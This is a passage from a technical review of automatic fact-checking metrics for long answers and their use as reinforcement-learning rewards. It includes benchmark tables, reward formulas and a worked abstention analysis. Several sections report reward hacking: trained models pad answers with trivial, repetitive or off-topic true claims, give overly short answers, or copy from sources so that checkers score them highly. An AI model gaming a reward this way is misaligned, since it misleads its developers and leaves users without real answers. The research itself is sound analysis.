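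A newer comparison, in *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), is less favorable to all three. It tested checkers on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers with human labels. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The search counts are averages over this test set and another.

| Checker | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims it passed | Searches per response |
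|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 64.6 | 47.4% | 35.9 |
| SAFE | 62.1 | 65.6% | 106.9 |
| VeriScore | 60.9 | 50.3% | 19.2 |
| VeriFastScore | 65.0 | 36.3% | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 72.2 | 42.1% | none |
| EAVer, on Qwen3 8B | 74.1 | 35.9% | 3.1 |

VeriFastScore uses one trained model to extract and check claims. EAVer, which Zheng and colleagues developed, groups related claims, searches only when its confidence is low, and reuses what it finds. Even EAVer marked more than a third of the unsupported claims as supported.

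The scores cover only verdicts on claims worded roughly like the annotators' own. The older pipelines' claims matched less often, so the rows are not all scored on the same claims. Zheng and colleagues also report results on a second test set, which *VeriFastScore* (2025) introduced. According to that paper, VeriScore produced the set's labels, so a high score there shows agreement with another checker, not with people.

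### Where each step goes wrong

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can remove the context needed to check them. From a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, FActScore extracted "His notable film credits include The Game." This works when the checker already has Flaherty's Wikipedia page, but a search engine query would need his name. Replacing a pronoun with a name is easier than preserving a claim about how facts are connected. In an example from Song and colleagues, winning a 1968 karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without checking whether the victory affected the reputation.

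Other claims are too vague to check. One response said that a certain journal had published a systematic review on nicotine in 2019 but didn't identify the review, so annotators could neither confirm nor reject the claim.

A filter can also discard claims it should keep. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction on five texts, its relevance check removed 11 percent of 211 claims, and 58 percent of the removed claims were relevant. In an answer about beautiful castles, it removed the construction dates of a castle that the answer gave as an example.

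Retrieval causes more of the errors. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from their ChatGPT-based checker. In 70 percent of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence, and in another 17 percent, other passages distracted the model from the right one. In only 3 percent did the model misjudge the right passage without being distracted by others. Sometimes no single passage would have been enough, because a checker may need to read the whole page to establish, for example, that an actor did not appear in a film.

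Longer excerpts can replace search snippets, as in the FaStFact pipeline that *ElementCheck* (2026) describes, but they may not help much with difficult claims. Song and colleagues opened the full web pages for 15 claims that annotators had found inconclusive, and this settled only one. Two others were too vague to settle, and further searching on the remaining twelve found only weak evidence against one.

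A language model's own assumptions can also override the evidence. Several of Min and colleagues' checkers accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, though Wikipedia describes him as Canadian.

Even a pipeline without these faults would measure whether the retrieved documents support a claim, not whether the claim is true. Annotators checked 320 claims for VeriScore and found that the search results supported 55 percent, contradicted just under 3 percent and left 42 percent undecided. VeriScore counts both contradicted and undecided claims as unsupported, so most of its "unsupported" verdicts mean that the search found too little evidence to decide.

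Some of those claims are true. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 of ChatGPT's claims about little-known people that had no support in Wikipedia. Three were correct, including one about a memoir that Wikipedia didn't mention. A reward based on precision would penalize these three as much as invented claims. Fact-RLHF runs the same risk with true details missing from its captions.

Documents can also be wrong. A sentence in a Wikipedia article credited the film *Kick* with several awards for a debut director, while a Wikipedia table listed only one. A checker that retrieved the sentence but not the table would pass the false claim.

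### Raising the score without a false statement

Adding m easy, true claims to a response changes its precision from F/T to (F + m)/(T + m). Suppose the biography of Elsa Brandt gains six statements such as "Elsa Brandt is a person", "Elsa Brandt worked in science" and "Elsa Brandt, a scientist, did scientific work". Its precision rises from 0.67 to 10/12, or 0.83, even though the birth year is still wrong. A recall term makes this worse because the padding also raises recall, which reaches its maximum when K is 10, and F1@K rises from 0.50 to 0.91.

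The extractor can itself produce padding. SAFE extracted from a description of Longwood House the claims that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. Even a false claim can yield true fragments. In one biography that Min and colleagues labeled, the claim that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* had no support, but splitting the sentence also produced "Maalaala Mo Kaya is a TV show". Their annotators marked such fragments irrelevant, and the published scores count them against the response. A checker that only tests whether each fragment is true would give credit for them.

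Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained models to exploit this. They wrote example biographies, some full of trivial facts and others full of repetition, and used Mistral 7B to generate more. They then fine-tuned Mistral and GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write in each style. The table gives factual precision on biographies, in percent.

| Biographies from | FActScore | FActScore with CORE | SAFE | SAFE with CORE |
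|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Mistral, trivial facts | 83.0 | 36.2 | 84.8 | 29.6 |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0 | 21.9 | 80.6 | 14.5 |
| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82.2 | 0.7 | 70.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4 | 5.4 | 36.0 | 4.4 |

Without CORE, GPT-2 writing trivia outscored Mistral writing normally. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model has to be able to produce a true statement about a person before it can repeat one.

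CORE sits between the extractor and the checker and selects which claims count. It gives each claim c a weight for how surprising it would be to someone who knew only generic facts about the subject:

w(c) = −log P(c | generic facts)

The generic facts for a biography might be that the subject is a person, exists and is famous. A claim that these facts make 95 percent probable has a weight of about 0.05, and one they make 2 percent probable has a weight of about 3.9. CORE then chooses the set of claims with the highest total weight, provided that no chosen claim entails another. It therefore keeps one of several paraphrases and drops claims that follow from the generic facts. A separate constraint requires the original text to entail each claim, which removes claims that the extractor made up. The checker judges the remaining claims, and precision is the share that pass.

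The rule against entailment also keeps a response from raising its score by listing alternative answers. If a response states that a coin landed both heads and tails, splitting the statement gives one true claim and one false one, so precision is 50 percent. CORE can instead keep the combined claim, which is false, so the score is 0.

Jiang and colleagues also took the supported claims from ordinary biographies, made each one false with a probability of one half, and padded the result with sentences from the trivial and repetitive models. With enough padding, the damaged biographies scored higher than the clean originals on plain FActScore, but they never did with CORE.

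These tests show that CORE stops two known tricks. Jiang and colleagues had no human labels of the correct scores, and they didn't train a model against CORE's score to see what other tricks the model would learn. CORE also lowered the score of ordinary medical answers from 83.4 to 71.3 percent, perhaps because these answers also contain some easy claims.

New, informative facts about the wrong subject can also inflate precision. CORE can set the weight of irrelevant claims to zero, but among the standard metrics only SAFE filters them out, and its filter is unreliable. When Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, removed irrelevant claims from the long answers of several trained models, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points. The recall term rewards such claims too. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, call this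 term "helpfulness", although it only counts supported claims.

### Ranking responses for offline training

The first training methods to use these scores built preference pairs in advance. In 2023, Tian and colleagues introduced FactTune, which samples several responses to each prompt, scores them with FActScore and trains the policy with DPO to prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair. The training is offline because the pairs stay fixed while the policy changes.

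FLAME, which Lin and colleagues published in 2024, also changed the supervised stage. A classifier first identifies instructions that call for facts. For those, the policy is trained on its own earlier answers instead of human-written ones, so that it doesn't learn to state things it hasn't already learned. For the DPO stage, FLAME ranks responses to factual instructions by F/T and responses to other instructions by how well they follow them.

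Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME's four 70B models, using substitutes for the unreleased reward models and the retired judge. They reproduced the factual gain, with the fully trained model scoring 54.2 percent on FActScore's biographies, against the published 47.9. They did not reproduce the finding that helpfulness was unharmed. A judge preferred the model's answers to those of an ordinarily trained model in 37.7 percent of comparisons, against a published 51.2 percent, though the substitutes may explain part of the difference. They also applied FLAME and four other factuality methods to one 8B model. Apart from two results on long answers, none improved significantly on the untrained model.

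Ranking by precision tends to favor short responses. Min and colleagues found that claims late in a biography are wrong more often than early ones, partly because the early ones cover details such as nationality and profession, which texts mention more often than others. Suppose 90 percent of a model's first five claims are true and 60 percent of its next ten. On average, a response that stops after five claims has a precision of 0.90 and contains 4.5 true claims, while one that continues to fifteen has a precision of 0.70 and contains 10.5. The shorter response ranks higher, even though the longer one contains more than twice as many true claims.

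DPO can then learn to shorten answers instead of correcting them. To prevent this, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, sampled ten responses per prompt and accepted a pair only if the lengths differed by no more than 10 percent and the precisions by more than 0.1. They used the qualifying pair with the largest difference in precision. About 3,700 of 4,000 prompts yielded a usable pair, so matching lengths excluded few prompts.

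Developers can inspect and filter fixed pairs in this way before training begins. Online reinforcement learning needs a score for every new response, and the original VeriScore took about two minutes to produce each one. Chen and colleagues cut that to under five seconds, mainly by running the model calls and searches in parallel, which made it practical to use the score as a reward during training.

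## Using claim checks as a live training reward

When a policy trains online against a claim checker, it can learn from its current mistakes, but it can also learn to make statements that the checker rewards but readers don't want. Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a model this way, with VeriScore as the checker, and saw both effects.

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could learn to reason in a way that makes long answers more accurate. Existing reasoning models had done worse than the models they were built from. On six benchmarks of long answers, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7 percent factual precision, against 55.0 percent for DeepSeek-V3. Another reasoning model, QwQ 32B, scored 38.3 percent, against 51.4 percent for Qwen2.5 32B. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because reinforcement learning for such models concentrates on mathematics and code.

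### The terms of the reward

The reward has three terms:

R(x, y) = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · 1[ answer preferred to reference ]

F is again the number of supported claims and T the number of claims checked. A response that doesn't separate its reasoning from its answer in the required format gets a reward of −1 instead. VeriScore checks only the answer, so a false statement in the reasoning doesn't lower the reward unless the policy repeats it in the answer.

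The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator. This prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims and penalizes very short answers. An answer whose only claim is true scores 0.5, while one with ten true claims out of ten scores 0.91 and one with fifty out of fifty scores 0.98.

Adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the probability p that the checker would support it is greater than the current score, F/(T + 1), whether or not the claim helps answer the question. This is because the expected score after adding the claim is (F + p)/(T + 2). For example, an answer with 20 supported claims out of 25 scores 0.77, so adding a claim with an 80 percent chance of passing would raise the expected score, and adding one with a 70 percent chance would lower it.

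The second term rewards detail. It counts only supported claims, and because of the logarithm, each one adds less than the one before. The term also lowers the chance of passing that a claim needs to be worth adding. For the answer with 20 supported claims out of 25, setting λ to 0.1 lowers that threshold from 77 percent to 68 percent.

The third term is meant to keep the answer relevant. It adds μ if a judge prefers the policy's answer to an unverified reference answer, and nothing otherwise. The judge is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without further training, and it writes its own answer to the question before comparing the policy's answer with the reference. It is instructed not to focus on factuality or try to verify facts, since the other terms cover that.

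### Four answers to the same question

Suppose a user asks who Elsa Brandt is, and the policy writes four answers. The first contains only the claim that she is a chemist. The second contains fifty claims about her, forty of which pass. The third is an accurate article about the history of chemistry that never mentions her. The fourth is a good answer with twenty claims, one of them wrong. The judge rates the second and fourth answers above its own.

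| Answer | Supported / checked | Precision term only | λ = 0, μ = 0.1 | λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One true fact | 1 / 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Fifty mostly true facts | 40 / 50 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| True article, off topic | 50 / 50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Good answer | 19 / 20 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

The off-topic article scores higher than the good answer when the reward measures only precision. A relevance bonus of 0.1 puts the good answer slightly ahead, but with two errors it would have scored 0.96 and lost. Weighting detail heavily puts the article ahead again.

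Even in the middle setting, training can reinforce the article. Chen and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt and used a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. If these four answers formed a group, their average reward would be 0.84. The good answer would get an advantage of 0.16 and the article 0.14, so the update would make both more likely. Real groups are probably less varied, and when four attempts at a question have similar precision, a bonus of 0.1 is enough to determine which ones training favors.

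### Making the check fast enough

Chen and colleagues trained on about 4,000 prompts, which means about 16,000 responses to check. Checking them one after another would take 22 days at two minutes each, or 22 hours at five seconds each.

The original VeriScore goes through a response sentence by sentence. The faster version sends all the sentences to the claim extractor in one batch, starts the Google searches without waiting for earlier ones to finish, and then sends all the claims and their search results to the checker together. Llama 3.3 70B both extracts and checks the claims. Part of the speed comes from running eight copies of that model on 32 H100 GPUs. Training the policy and generating its responses used another 40 GPUs.

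Several methods reduce the resources needed for such a check. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) replaces live search with documents stored in advance and retrieves four short passages for each claim. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training begins. A single-pass checker such as *VeriFastScore* needs fewer model calls. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to imitate a compute-intensive checking pipeline. The probe is likely to copy the pipeline's mistakes and add some of its own.

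### Results on six benchmarks

Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on its own most precise responses to 3,000 prompts, which taught it to reason before answering. They then trained it with either DPO or GRPO on a separate set of prompts. To measure the win rate, they used GPT-4o to compare each trained model's answers with those of the original model.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
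|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | n/a |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then offline DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then online GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The main GRPO model, shown in the table, was trained with μ at 0.1 and λ at 0. Its reward therefore had no separate detail term, although the smoothed precision term is still higher for longer answers when precision is equal. Unsupported claims per answer fell by about half, from 22.1 to 10.8.

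DPO reached almost the same precision, so the advantage of online training is mainly a higher win rate. Most of that advantage seems to come from the reward. Chen and colleagues chose the DPO pairs by precision alone, and when they ran GRPO with only the precision term, the resulting model's win rate was 43.5 percent. Adding the relevance term therefore accounts for about 11 of the 17 points between DPO and the main model.

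In an answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York, for example, the untrained model named the wrong founder and made up a figure for annual emergency visits. The trained model left out both but still reported that the emergency department is one of the busiest in the city. It also made claims that would be true of almost any large hospital, such as that Bellevue is equipped to handle emergencies.

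Precision rose most on Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult questions, from 22.2 to 54.8 percent. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 scored 22.3 percent. Supported claims also rose, from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer, which would not be explained by the model leaving out what it doesn't know. Training may have brought out knowledge the model had not been using, or the model may have added easier but less relevant facts. Factory-Hard was also the only benchmark on which the main model's win rate was below half, at 47.1 percent.

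Chen and colleagues used VeriScore both to compute the training reward and to score the test outputs. The training version used Llama 3.3 70B, while the test version used VeriScore's original, smaller extractor and checker. They also used different judges for relevance. These differences make it less likely that the policy just learned the quirks of one model. But both versions use web search results as evidence and give credit for true statements that don't answer the question, so a policy that exploits either feature would score well on both.

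Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers, citing the cost. But at Min and colleagues' price of $4 per response, checking 100 answers from each of two models would have cost about $800.

Amatya and colleagues audited the checker, VeriScore, on 300 claims from six other models. Where their two annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 percent of the claims it accepted and 65 percent of those it rejected. This suggests that it wrongly penalizes more claims than it wrongly rewards. But the claims both annotators agreed on were probably easier to judge, and VeriScore accepted half of the unsupported claims in Zheng and colleagues' test set.

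### True statements about something else

In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law instead. This answer was a content-level exploit because it had high precision, plenty of detail and no false statements, but told the user almost nothing about Wildes.

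Chen and colleagues trained the same model with different weights to see how the reward affects such behavior. The figures are averages over the six benchmarks.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
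| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, heavy detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

On precision and the number of supported claims alone, the second model is better than the first. But GPT-4o preferred its answers to the untrained model's in only 36.9 percent of comparisons, the lowest rate in the table. Precision rose by almost five points despite the reward for detail, even though longer answers leave more room for mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that the answers contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Such statements are unlikely to be wrong, so they raise both precision and the number of supported claims.

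The relevance term raised the win rate above half but lowered precision by 1.6 points. With a small weight on detail as well, the model made more supported claims and the win rate stayed just above half. With ten times that weight, the number of supported claims nearly doubled from the untrained model's 23.5, but the win rate fell to 45.7 percent. Unsupported claims also rose, as expected from the lower threshold for doubtful claims.

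In the first row's run, the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, even though Chen and colleagues, like others, warn that optimizing for precision alone leads to shorter, less detailed answers. The 1 in the denominator probably helped keep answers from shrinking, though no run in the table tests plain F/T. The run still produced irrelevant answers.

The ablation does not count irrelevant statements directly, and a win rate also reflects other qualities. In a smaller reproduction of the method, Amatya and colleagues counted claims that were supported but irrelevant, which they call *filler claims*, and found that the reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography. When asked about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, their model said it didn't know of him and explained what garden designers do. The precision term gave this answer 0.93. An answer about Alexandre Hohagen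 explained the origins of his name and scored 0.75, and one about Rangi Te Kanawa switched to the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

The model that wrote these answers had trained without the relevance term, but adding it would have changed their scores by at most 0.1. In the same tests, about 35 percent of the claims in the untrained model's biographies passed, so a typical attempt at a real biography would score roughly 0.45 even with the full relevance bonus. A plain "I don't know" contains no claims and scores 0, or 0.1 if the judge prefers it. Therefore, for people the policy can say little about accurately, an admission of ignorance padded with unrelated facts scores higher than either an honest attempt or a plain admission.

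This shows that the reward allows the exploit, but not that Amatya and colleagues' training increased it. For every model that answered at length, 36 to 46 percent of biographies contained filler claims, and the model trained on this reward was at the low end of that range. The filler label is also unreliable. Where the two annotators agreed, they confirmed only 55 percent of the claims the automatic filter had marked irrelevant. The falling win rate in Chen and colleagues' longer runs is stronger evidence that training can make answers less relevant.

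When the policy has source documents in its prompt, it can also pass safely by copying from them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) treats this as reward hacking, because checks against a source favor sentences taken from it. The paper cites earlier research on AI search engines, where answers with more precise citations contained more text copied from their sources and seemed less useful to readers.

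### Results from other groups

Amatya and colleagues could run only 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original training, and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on a set of general factual questions, while the number of supported claims fell on both. The published gains on similar tests were about 20 points. Adding the relevance term made no measurable difference. They treat the result as a limit on what a tenth of the training can achieve, not as a refutation of the published gains.

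The supervised stage had a larger effect than the reinforcement learning. It lowered the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.6 to 23.6 percent, and after GRPO the accuracy was 23.1 percent. Most of the model's answers to these short questions didn't use the format that the reward requires, so what it learned from long answers had not fully carried over.

Luo and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with a VeriScore reward on four models as a baseline for their own method. Averaged over five benchmarks, F1@K rose by 6.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.7 points for Qwen3 14B, but fell by less than a point each for Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. Chen and colleagues trained only a Llama model, so their large gain may depend partly on where that model started.

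### Answers that shrink

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, ran into the problem that Chen and colleagues' smoothed score helps to avoid. They trained Qwen3 4B and MiMo 7B, a reasoning model from Xiaomi, with a reward for long answers that depends on every claim:

R = all claims supported (1 or 0) − 0.2 · format penalty − 0.2 · density penalty

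A language model sets the density penalty at 1 for an answer with no extra detail, 0.5 for one with some, and 0 for a rich answer. If each claim has a 95 percent chance of passing, independently of the others, a bare answer with five claims passes 77 percent of the time. Subtracting the weighted penalty of 0.2 gives an expected reward of 0.57. A rich answer with fifteen claims has no penalty but passes only 46 percent of the time, so its expected reward is 0.46, and the policy earns more by giving the bare answer.

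The table shows the training results. FACTS Grounding uses questions about a document in the prompt, while FActScore and LongFact test the model's recall. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Model and benchmark | Claims per answer | Correct claims | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo 7B, FACTS Grounding | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85.2% → 94.0% | 12.1 → 5.1 |
| MiMo 7B, FActScore | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19.1% → 27.2% | 3.8 → 3.1 |
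| MiMo 7B, LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7% → 91.2% | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, FACTS Grounding | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, FActScore | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |

The share of correct claims rose in every row, but the shorter answers lost more correct claims when the model was more accurate to begin with. On FActScore, where most of MiMo's claims were initially wrong, it dropped about eight claims per answer but lost less than one correct claim. On FACTS Grounding, where most of its claims were already correct, it dropped about nine and lost seven correct ones. Some of those may have been unnecessary, since a short answer to a question about a document can be a good one. But Wang and colleagues describe overly brief, uninformative answers as a common failure in their experiments and call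 it reward hacking.

They tried three remedies. The density penalty kept training stable, but as the table shows, the answers still became much shorter.

Wang and colleagues also tried a win-rate reward, which gave a score of 1 if a judge, told to ignore accuracy, found the new answer more informative than the original model's. This barely increased the number of claims. They suspect that the judge kept choosing the new, shorter answers because the original model's answers contained so many false claims, which would mean the judge did not ignore accuracy.

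The third remedy's reward was the number of claims in the new answer divided by the number in the original model's answer, capped at 1. Answers became longer late in training, but this remedy had the lowest accuracy of the three on all three benchmarks. The ratio counts every claim, so a false statement raises it as much as a true one. Chen and colleagues' detail term counts only supported claims, so it doesn't directly reward false statements, but it still rewards irrelevant ones.

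## Binary rewards and the choice to abstain

When a reward depends on factual precision, a policy can offset a false claim by adding true ones. A binary reward prevents this by giving the whole response 0 if any error is detected and 1 otherwise. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI tested such a reward, called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). Two Qwen3 models trained with it became considerably more accurate, and the quality of their answers hardly changed. But a response with no claims has no errors, so "I don't know" earns the same reward as a correct answer.

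### One verdict for the whole response

The researchers collected the evidence before training. They took prompts from WildChat, a set of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and kept those whose recorded answers contained checkable facts. For each prompt, they searched Google using the recorded answer and stored up to ten web pages. They dropped any prompt that yielded fewer than three pages.

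During training, a keyword search selects the eight stored passages that best match the policy's response. The verifier, Qwen3 32B, processes the prompt, response and passages together and checks for contradictions. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 otherwise. Because the verifier doesn't extract separate claims, it needs only one pass, and training is two to four times faster than with a VeriScore reward.

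In the earlier biography of Elsa Brandt, the wrong birth year contradicts a retrieved page, so the response gets a reward of 0 no matter how many easy true claims the policy adds. If the policy corrects or deletes the year, the reward becomes 1, even though no page confirms that she won the Keller Prize.

The prize passes because the verifier checks whether the documents contradict a claim, not whether they support it. Its instructions explicitly allow information that the documents don't mention, so an invented clinical trial would pass unless a retrieved passage conflicted with it. The risk is greater for topics that the recorded answer doesn't cover, since the researchers used that answer to find the pages.

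Requiring support for every claim would make a binary reward very hard to earn. At the rates annotators found for VeriScore (55 percent of claims supported, just under 3 percent contradicted), a response with twenty independent claims would contain no contradicted claims about 54 percent of the time, but all twenty would be supported less than once in 100,000 responses. Nearly every response would earn 0, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose rewards are all equal.

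### Accuracy and answer quality

The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B. The long-form error rate is the share of claims that retrieved documents don't support, averaged over biographies and descriptions of other subjects. The short-form rate is the share of questions the model answers wrongly when it is allowed to say "I don't know". AlpacaEval is a win rate against a fixed set of answers, adjusted for length.

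| Training of Qwen3 8B | Long-form errors | Short-form errors | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| RL, general quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| RL, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| RL, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The long-form test counts unsupported claims as errors, although the training reward penalized only contradicted ones. So the policy did not simply replace contradicted claims with invented ones that no document mentions. But more than a third of its claims were still unsupported after training.

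On long answers, Binary RAR beat the VeriScore reward by only about three points. Its larger advantage was in answer quality, where the VeriScore model lost 12.5 points. That comparison somewhat favors Binary RAR, because the paper describes no relevance term in the VeriScore reward, and Chen and colleagues at Meta had added one to prevent this kind of decline. The researchers also stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10 percent on any test of general ability, including AlpacaEval, so Binary RAR's stable AlpacaEval score partly reflects when they stopped.

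Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly removed false ones. Biographies are a favorable test because most of the model's claims were wrong before training. Models trained with Wang and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward also lost few correct claims on biographies but more on easier material.

Three variants help show which parts of the reward matter. One kept the contradiction test but rewarded the share of uncontradicted claims, and the policy learned to add correct but less relevant statements. Another had the verifier rate the whole response from 0 to 10, and the policy exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. The third turned VeriScore into a binary reward with a threshold at 50 percent precision, which also reduced answer quality. A response with many errors can still pass that threshold, so padding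 can still help.

Luo and colleagues had less success with Binary RAR when they used it as a baseline. Averaged over five benchmarks, F1@K rose by 6.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 1.0 for Qwen3 14B, stayed level for Qwen3 8B, and fell by 0.9 for Qwen3 4B.

The result for Qwen3 8B is hard to reconcile with the original biography counts. If K were 20, a change from 8.8 correct claims out of 30.0 to 8.6 out of 13.6 would raise F1@K from about 0.35 to 0.51, but Luo and colleagues measured a change on biographies from 39.9 to 40.1 on a scale of 100. Differences in training data or duration might explain the gap, but the large gains for Qwen3 need another replication.

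### Why abstaining earns as much as a correct answer

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 20 percent of its samples, answers wrongly in 70 percent and abstains in 10 percent. Under Binary RAR, correct answers and abstentions both earn 1, while wrong answers earn 0, assuming the verifier catches them all. The reward therefore does not favor answering over abstaining, and the KL penalty is what keeps the model answering.

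The KL-regularized objective from earlier shows how this works. For one prompt, it is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Now define a second policy that multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β):

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Z is the sum of all the multiplied probabilities, so dividing by it makes the new ones add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into J gives

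J(π) = β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π\* )

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best possible policy is π\*.

With β at 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies a response's starting probability by e², or about 7.4, before the division by Z. With β at 0.2, the factor is about 148. The last row shows an ordinary accuracy reward, which is given only for correct answers.

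| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| Binary RAR, β = 0.5 | 50.7% | 24.0% | 25.3% |
| Binary RAR, β = 0.2 | 65.6% | 1.5% | 32.8% |
| Accuracy reward, β = 0.2 | 97.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |

Under Binary RAR, a weaker penalty removes more wrong answers, but correct answers remain exactly twice as common as abstentions because both grow by the same factor.

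This idealization assumes that training reaches the optimum and that each question can be treated separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group and averages the KL term over tokens, so the values of β in the table don't correspond directly to the settings in a training run.

Averages over many questions can also behave differently from a single question. If the model never knows the answer to a question, it can earn the reward only by abstaining, and the optimum moves almost entirely to "I don't know". If it always knows the answer, training has nothing to change. The results on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, look more like a mixture of these two cases. The table combines the published error rates with the accuracy on attempted questions. GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

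| Qwen3 8B | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA, after training | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA, before training | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA, after training | 44% | 28% | 28% |

Training eliminated about 18 wrong answers for every correct one lost on PopQA, and about five on GPQA. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy was slightly higher than before training on both sets, so the model had not lost knowledge. However, they compared it only with other trained models, not with the sampling method that Yue and Vance found to be about as good as training at choosing when to abstain.

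The formula also helps explain what happened when the researchers weakened the penalty. With β at 0.001, the policy earned its reward by giving brief, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. In the single-question example, a policy that always abstained would fall short of the optimum by β · log 3, which is only about 0.001 when β is 0.001. At that strength, a useful policy and a useless one score almost the same on the objective, so chance or ease of learning can determine which one training produces.

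How large the penalty must be to be safe probably depends on the model. The main run with Qwen3 8B used the supposedly weak value of 0.001 without this problem, while Qwen3 4B used 0.003.

### The confidence threshold in a scoring rule

A developer can make the choice between answering and abstaining explicit by paying a different amount for each outcome. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns a, and a wrong answer earns −λ. If the policy has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)λ on average. This is greater than a when

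p > (a + λ) / (1 + λ)

| Rule | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half credit for abstaining | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Equal penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Triple penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | never |

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) traces this threshold to a rule Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2025, arguing that grading answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing. The first row shows why, since answering is worthwhile even with a 1 percent chance of being right.

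Half credit for abstaining and an equal penalty for wrong answers are the same rule on different scales. Adding 1 to the equal-penalty scores and dividing by 2 gives the half-credit scores. GRPO's normalization removes this difference in scale, so both rules produce identical advantages.

Under the equal-penalty rule, in a group with two correct answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.6, each wrong one about −0.7, and the abstention about 0.4. Training reinforces the abstention, but less than the correct answers. With Binary RAR, the correct answers and the abstention would each get about 1.3.

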